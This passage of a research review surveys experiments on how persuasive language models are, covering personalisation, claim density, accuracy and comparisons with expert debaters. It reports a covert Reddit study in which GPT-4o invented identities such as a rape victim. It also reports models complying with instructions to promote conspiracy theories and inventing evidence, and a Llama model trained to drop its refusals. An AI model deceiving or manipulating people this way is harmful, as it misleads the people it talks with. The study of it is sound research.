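The human debaters were handicapped, as they were strangers with a few minutes to prepare who often had to defend something they didn't believe. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 kept its advantage (+122.8%), but so few debates remained that the margin of error ran from +6.2% to +367.3%. GPT-4 was handicapped too, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more. On the ten topics where opinions were strongest, its advantage over people was not significant.

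About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who thought they were facing an AI, rightly or wrongly, moved further towards their opponent's position. It might be easier to concede to a machine than to a person, or people might have assumed that a well-made argument came from a machine. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced GPT-4's advantage only slightly, to 70.2%.

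### Paid persuaders, with right and wrong answers

The debate topics had no right answers, so the results couldn't show whether a persuader was informing or misleading people, and the humans had no financial reason to win. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a quiz. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts, either alone or with a persuader they could chat with about each question. The persuader was either one of the other 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024.

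For each question, the software assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and the quiz taker did not know which. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner pushed the right answer | Correct answers when the partner pushed the wrong answer |
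|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more than human partners did when it was truthful and did more harm when it wasn't. Another measure is how often people chose the answer their partner argued for. They chose Claude's answer more often than a human's, by 3.5 percentage points when the answer was right (88.6% against 85.1%) and by 10.3 points when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). People still avoided the wrong answer more than half the time, whoever argued for it.

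The quiz itself, rather than any special skill at deception, may explain the difference. People working alone got 70% right, so Claude could raise their scores by at most 30 points but lower them by as much as 70. It corrected about two-fifths of the answers that people would have got wrong, and led them to wrong answers on about a fifth of the questions they would have got right.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about a point with each question, while the humans stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human's false argument made no such difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned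 to discount the AI's advice after seeing that it was unreliable. This is encouraging, though half of the advice in the experiment was bad.

Their follow-up with DeepSeek v3 was less favourable to AI. DeepSeek beat the humans by 6.5 points at persuading people of wrong answers, but did not beat them at persuading people of right answers or overall. The test is also weaker because Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment instead of recruiting new ones.

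Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it wrote with more conviction. They tested five features of the persuaders' writing: length, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", intensifiers such as "deeply", and absolute words such as "completely" and "definitely". For each feature, they checked whether Claude differed from the humans and whether quiz takers complied more with persuaders who showed more of it. When they tested all five together, only absolute words met both conditions.

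Liu and colleagues estimate that absolute words account for only about 1.4 points of the total 7.9-point lead. Their estimate for length is 4.8 points, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero. DeepSeek used absolute words even more than Claude did but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that confident language may simply go along with something else that persuades people, because nobody varied the wording at random. An experiment that gave everyone the same argument in a hesitant and a confident version would be a better test.

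On a typical question, the human persuaders wrote 14 words in total and Claude wrote 70. Payment made them more motivated than the average volunteer, but people who write so little are not strong competition, so the result makes Claude superhuman only in the weakest sense. Newer models have a clearer lead over ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead of 8.2 points on a 0–100 scale, in an experiment that also included champion debaters.

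### Is personalisation the source of AI's power?

Many people assume that AI persuasion is dangerous because it can fit the message to the person. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, calls this the "industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, meaning that a company can now address each customer as precisely as a salesperson who knew everything about them.

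The GPT-4 debates seemed to strongly support the idea that knowing the opponent helps. GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had personal data about its opponents. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported almost the same pattern with 820 participants. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* inferred from the preprint's results that personalisation was "crucial" to the model's performance.

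That inference doesn't follow, because the two versions of GPT-4 could have performed similarly even though only one had a statistically significant result. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The published paper originally reported that this difference was also significant, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if personal data made no difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, that this was a calculation error and the correct p-value is 0.07. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from −2.9% to +127.6%.

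So personalisation may well have helped, perhaps a lot, but the experiment was too small to show it. The correction doesn't affect GPT-4's lead over humans when it had data about its opponent. The correction is recent, and many summaries of the study still describe the old result.

By contrast, a larger experiment found no overall benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some readers got a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a generic message, and a third group got one tailored to incorrect information, so a Democrat might read a message meant for a Republican. Compared with a control group, the generic messages moved people by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly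 tailored ones by 3.12. Overall, the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from the generic ones, but they did significantly worse on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no detectable difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts thought that the same arguments for a policy might work best on nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have had a crude idea of what groups such as older Democrats believe, and relied on stereotypes.

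Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from four sets of studies with 1,788 participants. They had models from the ChatGPT family write messages tailored to particular personalities and moral outlooks. In one study, people compared an iPhone advertisement written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one written for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted they were, the more effective they found the first. Of the 33 such effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. In the last study, the researchers already knew each participant's personality and had the model write an advertisement for that person. People who saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more, on a scale that went up to $2,000, than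 people who saw a generic one. Tailoring made no significant difference for Nike trainers.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, or how much they would pay. Hackenburg and Margetts asked people for their opinion on the issue and compared it with the opinion of people who had read nothing. A reader may recognise that an advertisement suits them without wanting the phone any more than before. There is a hint of this in the Matz studies, where the effects on willingness to pay were generally weaker than those on ratings, and disappeared in the one study that was preregistered (its plan was made public beforehand).

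The message used for comparison matters at least as much. Most of the Matz studies compared a message tailored to the reader's personality with one tailored to a different personality. The correctly tailored message can do better in that comparison because the wrong one puts people off, even if the correct one is no better than a generic message. Only the Rome and Nike study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones, and tailoring succeeded in one of two cases. Hackenburg and Margetts made both comparisons, and found that correctly tailored messages did better than wrongly tailored ones, though not significantly, and worse than untailored ones.

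The teams argued mostly about a third difference, the kind of information the model had. Teeny and Matz wrote to the journal that they would expect a null result from "simple sociodemographics", and that psychological traits work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, wrote that age, race and party strongly influence political opinions and are the facts real campaigns have about voters. They agreed that their experiment did not rule out gains from richer data or better methods. Personality may matter more for a holiday, where an advertisement can promise nightlife to one person and museums to another, than for a sanctions policy that is the same for everybody. But *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported an advantage for political advertisements matched to personality. Like most of the Matz results,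 this finding is based on how persuasive people thought the advertisements were.

Other experiments that measured opinions directly give little support to personalisation. Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In October 2026 Dalmiere and colleagues reported that GPT-4 texts fitted to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. They used the ten topics from the GPT-4 debates on which opinions had moved the most. They did not test generic GPT-4 texts, so their result can't show how much personalisation added.

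The word "personalisation" is a little misleading in a conversation, because a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone learns what they think from their first reply and can answer that objection instead of a typical one. GPT-4 was already adapting to its opponent in this way when it debated without personal data. The survey answers added only what it could infer from six demographic facts beyond what the person had just said, which may not be much. A later experiment with about 77,000 people, large enough to detect small differences, found that personalisation helped only slightly in conversation. On this evidence, most of what AI persuaders achieve comes from a general ability to argue, and personal data add a modest amount at best.

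### The covert test on Reddit

The highest ranking for an AI persuader in this period came from outside the laboratory, on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write for anonymous accounts there without telling the users. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. The same model reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, which used arguments in the style of the forum.

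The model also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The users had invited people to argue with them but had not agreed to be in an experiment, and some were weighing painful experiences that the model had made up.

Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the test more realistic, because anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie as well. That is a fair point about danger, but the lying makes the test hard to interpret as a measure of skill. An honest user can't invent a trauma to suit the argument, and the ranking does not separate what the model gained by arguing well from what it gained by lying. The percentile places the accounts above nearly everyone else on the forum, but a typical user there may put little effort into a comment. The percentile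 also doesn't measure how many minds changed or by how much.

The test has no published paper, so outsiders can't check how the researchers chose which posts to answer or how they ranked the human users, and either choice could change the percentile. The results are decent evidence that GPT-4o could change the minds of people who didn't know they were talking to a machine, but they aren't enough to show that the model was better than skilled persuaders.

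## What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Personal data explain little of how persuasive chatbots are, so other factors must make some more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for these factors in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, participants discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant of one of 707 positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

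The experiments randomly varied which model each person talked to, what extra training that model had, which of eight persuasion strategies it followed and whether it had information about the person. Some participants read a 200-word AI message instead, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. No humans acted as persuaders, so the experiments can show what makes an AI more persuasive, but not whether it is more persuasive than people.

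Conversation clearly persuaded people more than a static message did, which earlier, smaller experiments had left in doubt. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a static message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52% of the static messages' effects, which were 6.1 and 6.9 points, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Conversation may have worked better partly because nine minutes of it contain far more argument than a 200-word message. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

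### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the best of many draft replies, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
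| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 | 8.5 |

The first row is a prediction from a line fitted to the results of 17 models, whose computing power varied more than ten-thousandfold. The cleanest evidence comes from the open models, which all had the same later training. Among them, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. A flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line did, so the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The relationship is much less clear among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although both are far larger according to outside estimates.

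The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That gain is larger than the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. It must come from what OpenAI did after the initial training run, but OpenAI keeps those methods secret. Persuasiveness can therefore increase a lot without a bigger model. This helps explain how persuasion could advance faster than general intelligence, as Altman predicted, or more slowly if developers train for other things.

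Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to persuade. They trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference. Separately, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted score. Choosing replies this way helped the open models much more than the commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

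With this selection, the persuasive effect of a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

These results partly support Barnes' argument that persuasion is easy to train. Using tens of thousands of scored conversations to choose among finished drafts made weaker models much more persuasive, but strong ones only slightly more so. Barnes had in mind far more data, 30 million conversations, and choosing among drafts is a mild form of training. The scores were also collected right after each conversation, so the selection could have favoured short-lived effects, as Barnes feared.

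Imitation did help in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages, and 835 Americans read texts from one of the stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The first stage trained the model on conspiracy websites to override its remaining tendency to refuse requests. The second trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 measurement. The third used preference optimisation, which trained it to favour whichever of two arguments had persuaded readers more. Texts from the second stage shifted readers' opinions 73% further than texts from the first, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage produced no detectable further gain.

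The two results on imitation may not conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a sensible discussion, while Dalmiere and colleagues started with one that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites. Training on ordinary arguments may mostly have taught that model to write a competent essay. That ability also accounted for much of the difference in persuasiveness between large and small models in static messages.

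The null result for preference optimisation is weak evidence that the method doesn't increase persuasion, because the third stage reused the second stage's data. The experiment had about 175 people per group, so it could also have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. The study also needs repeating because its GPT-4 texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, whereas much larger experiments found that GPT-4 texts were more persuasive.

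Changing a model's instructions took less work than training it. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, and telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their effect by 27%. The next-best strategy gained 1.37 points. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Deep canvassing may have done badly because a model that spends the first few of its seven turns asking questions has fewer left to make a case.

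Using personal information helped least. The researchers tried three methods, and the most elaborate chose replies based on each person's party, ideology, demographics and stated reasons. None of the methods added more than a point, and the average gain was between 0.22 and 0.64 points, allowing for the margin of error.

### Does packing in more claims persuade people?

Hackenburg and colleagues attributed much of this pattern to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count, but "families deserve better" would not.

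Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list every claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. To check the method, they hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages, and these counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect). They then compared the average number of claims with the average opinion afterwards for each of the eight strategies. Strategies that produced more claims moved people further, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies. At 0.30 points each, 15 extra claims would correspond to a shift of 4.5 points.

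The experiments assigned people to strategies at random, so they show that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. They are weaker evidence that the number of claims causes the effect, because nobody randomly varied that number while keeping everything else the same. An instruction to use evidence may also make replies longer, better organised or more confident, and Liu and colleagues favoured expressed conviction as the explanation for Claude's success in their quiz. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also very uncertain because it rests on only eight strategies. The estimate is 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

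The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Choosing the best of many drafts made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about a third of a point, so the selection must have improved something else as well. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, or 75% among commercial models alone. Later evidence does fit the idea that quantity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that coached experts could tie an AI limited to human speed and message length.

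### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its scores also agreed well with those of the fact-checkers. It scored 81% of claims above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When models were instructed to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and by 10 to 14 points for GPT-4.5. The March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower than its predecessor's. Choosing the most persuasive drafts lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive.

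To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method of increasing persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. This is well above the ceiling of roughly 12 points suggested for static messages. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims each, compared with an overall average of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

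The evidence suggests that making things up doesn't make models more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In one test, they told a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. False claims seem more like a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 in nine minutes may run out of good ones.

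### Does the truth have an advantage?

On most political questions, both sides have true facts to draw on, but an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory usually has to defend something false. It should therefore struggle to persuade people if accurate arguments are inherently more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false. The AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the participant's theory.

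| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are changes on a 0–100 scale, measured without a control group. Costello and colleagues didn't include one because earlier work had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

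The models could invent evidence in every row except the third. In the first two rows, they were on average no more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when promoting the conspiracy. Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. People in the first experiment rated the AI as equally unbiased whichever side it took, and rated its arguments slightly higher when it promoted the conspiracy.

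Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies and did not significantly weaken its debunking. Promotion became less effective partly because in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the conspiracy, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. But even when it did argue for the conspiracy, it had only 64% of its usual effect. The reduction comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants, so it is less certain than the comparison between promotion and debunking, to which participants were randomly assigned within each experiment.

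The accurate version still made people more likely to believe conspiracies. A model can mislead using only true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Checking its claims one by one would not catch this. Even in the quarter of standard GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a conspiracy raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

This seems to conflict with the Llama test, in which permission to fabricate did not help. The difference in subject matter probably explains why. A model arguing for a tax cut has many true facts to use and gains little from inventing any, but a model arguing that the moon landing was faked soon needs to invent some. Newer models that lied more were not more persuasive either. When promoting conspiracies, Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 89%, yet Claude raised belief more.

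When told to promote a conspiracy, GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, complied in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% and declined outright in about 16%, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, although the other three developers' models did not. Such resistance protects people only from users of that model, because anyone with an open model can remove the open model's safeguards.

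Corrections also worked. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy, participants learned that it had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one at a time. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. Participants got a full correction within minutes, which is unlikely to happen for someone misled by a chatbot at home.

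Debunking did have two other advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI debunked their theory, compared with 7% when the AI promoted it. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were imaginary, but people apparently hesitate to repeat in public a claim that they have only partly come to believe.

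### People argue back less with a machine

An AI's persuasiveness may depend partly on whether people think it is an AI or a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who argued against their view. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was an AI. A language model with the same instructions wrote all the replies, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they believed about their partner.

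People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that people see little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change, and many described an AI's position as hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens people's existing beliefs by making them think of reasons for them, and people who just listen don't get that protection.

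Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, and when they had the goal of persuading it. Its advantage over a supposed human disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. These experiments are better evidence than the similar pattern in the GPT-4 debates, because people in those debates had formed their own beliefs about their opponent. However, the topics were light, and people may defend their views more strongly on a topic like abortion than on one like exercise.

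If this effect is general, part of any AI's lead over human persuaders could come from listeners being less guarded with an AI, at least when they know which they are talking to. That advantage could also weaken as people get used to chatbots that concede a point. Costello and colleagues found a hint of this. Frequent users of AI shifted their views less, while people who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions. Age, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference. These are correlations, since people can't be randomly assigned years of experience with chatbots.

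### What would later models do better?

Training after the initial run has the most room to improve. The selection method made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, but it chose among replies that all followed the same strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing across strategies would work better. A developer could also train the persuading model directly on the outcomes of conversations, and could pay for far more conversations than a university can. The jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o suggests that ordinary commercial training can have a large effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

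Larger models should also be more persuasive, but each gain of about 1.6 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last. More capable models could also find more facts that are both true and relevant, which would weaken the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Among the open models with identical later training, larger ones were already more accurate. GPT-4o was also almost as good at debunking conspiracy theories when it had to stay accurate, so the trade-off is probably not inherent to persuasion.

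The number of claims a chatbot can make has a firmer limit, because a person has to read them. In the last conspiracy experiment, the newer models wrote an average of about 2,580 words, and a typical conversation lasted 9.6 minutes. That is around 270 words a minute, about as fast as most adults read, and participants also had to type their replies in that time. A model gains nothing by writing faster than a person can read, so later models will have to choose better claims instead of adding more.

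Personalisation seems to have a limited effect because the same arguments appear to work best on most people. But none of these studies tested a chatbot that had talked to someone for years and so knew much more about them than a survey can collect. All the factors that make a chatbot persuasive also act on the same listener, whose opinion can't move past the end of the scale and who can end the conversation at any time.

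## Can AI out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers?

Most of the people compared with AI in earlier conversation experiments had little practice at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with much stronger persuaders, including world championship debaters and professional charity fundraisers. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, posted the results that June and revised the paper in November. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, each with one of 295 human persuaders, one of six AI models or, in the control group, an AI that kept to a neutral topic.

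The first three experiments used ten positions on British policy, each worded to include its main drawback. One called for a higher state pension age, despite the burden this would put on older people with demanding jobs. Others concerned the monarchy, immigration, assisted suicide and a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Participants answered three questions about a position, each on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then matched each participant with an online persuader, without revealing whether it was a human or an AI. The two took strict turns typing, and the participant could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Afterward, the participant answered the same questions again.

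These participants earned about £12 an hour and could come back for up to five sessions, each on a different issue. The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. For the policy debates, all had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

### The human persuaders and their results

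The random laypeople came from Prolific, which also supplied the people they tried to persuade, so they were much like the human opponents in the GPT-4 debates. The tournament winners were also members of the public, but they had first got through a four-round online persuasion contest, and they competed for a tiered pool of prizes. Such a contest is a sensible way to find good persuaders because it selects people who change minds, whatever their job or education.

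The elite debaters had competed at world championships. Debating at that level takes quick thinking and a wide stock of arguments, but debaters normally try to impress judges rather than convince their opponents. The 19 canvassers came from a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

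The experts had plenty of help and good reasons to try. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, went through hours of live, structured practice and competed for bonuses of £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
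| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points relative to the control group, which puts AI's effect at about 12.8 points. If AI did about as well in the other experiments, random laypeople moved people by 4 to 5 points, tournament winners by about 7 and elite debaters by about 8. So the debaters could clearly persuade people, but AI was about 50% more effective. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of around 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

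The canvassers did no better than talented amateurs, which is a little surprising. Canvassers normally meet people in person, though, and may not have been able to use much of what they learned in those 10,000 conversations when typing.

The lead over canvassers is between 4.3 and 7.5 points after allowing for the margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Around 5% of matched participants left before giving a final opinion, and in the first two experiments fewer left conversations with AI than with humans. If the people who quit on a human were unusually easy or hard to persuade, the comparison would be unfair. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the leads under the worst assumptions about who had quit, and AI stayed ahead.

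They also estimated how persuasive each person was, and nobody's estimate exceeded the AI's. A few people could have been better than the AI even if their group's average was lower. But the researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group, which is only around 50 for each canvasser, so the individual estimates must be uncertain by several points. Statistical models of this kind also usually pull extreme estimates towards the group's average, to guard against flukes. Someone among the 295 may have been able to match the AI, but probably nobody was far better.

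### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. First, 43 of the elite debaters came back to train with a tool based on the same AI they had lost to. According to Clark, the debaters could chat with the AI, see the instructions it had received, and read their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far it had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have said in their place at any point in those conversations. Few persuaders get feedback this precise, since voters don't rate their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a canvasser.

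AI led the debaters by 4.6 points before coaching and still led by 4.1 points after it. The researchers concluded that coaching had narrowed the gap, but the half-point change is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so coaching may have had very little effect.

Next, the researchers limited the AI to the pace at which the debaters had written in the first experiment, an average of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Adding a delay was easy. Controlling the length was harder, because language models follow word limits only loosely, and some models kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day to correct for what the model had done so far:

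requested length = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × model's average so far) ÷ share of conversations remaining

Suppose half the conversations are finished and the model has averaged 61 words. The request for the next day is then (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words. If the model averages 41 words in the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

Under this limit, AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. Participants were randomly assigned to the limited or the unlimited AI, so the limit caused the drop. At the same pace, the models were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who had trained against them.

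### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won by giving people more information in the time available. They used an automated system to extract fact-checkable claims from every conversation. When AI could write freely, it made about 37 claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation. It made about 12 when it had to keep to human speed and length. Both counts are for AI, so they don't show how many more claims it made than people did.

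Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. When the researchers limited the AI, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by almost 12 points. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much. If AI persuaded people mainly through warmth, we would expect those two ratings to fall the most.

The kinds of persuader that made more claims on average also tended to be more persuasive. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, and the relationship was about equally strong among the humans alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The remaining gap was about a point, and its size and direction depended on whether they included the limited AI.

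This is good evidence for the volume explanation, but it isn't proof. As in the 2025 experiments, nobody randomly varied the number of claims alone. The limit made messages shorter, so the AI had less room to answer objections or explain how a fact bore on the issue. It also made people wait a minute and a half for each reply, which is boring. The 89% comes from comparing the averages of a small number of groups, and champion debaters differ from random members of the public in many other ways. Some of the influence could also run the other way, because a participant who is warming to an argument may stay longer and hear more claims.

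The ratings suggest that part of AI's lead may also have come from how people respond to machines. The limited AI was rated 7.5 points more human, and Tomaino found that people argue back less with a partner they believe is a machine. Participants had not been told what their partner was, but a long, well-organised reply that arrives almost at once is a strong hint. The limit removed that hint, so people may have begun to defend their views as they would against a person. A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the length and speed of the messages the same, telling everyone that they are talking to an AI, and randomly varying how many facts it uses.

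Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) argues that AI is likely to become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. But if AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, extra speed can only help so much. The researchers fitted persuasiveness to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further gain takes several times as many. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. The next 4 points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds, and nobody can take in facts at that rate for a quarter of an hour. Better facts might still make AI more persuasive, though.

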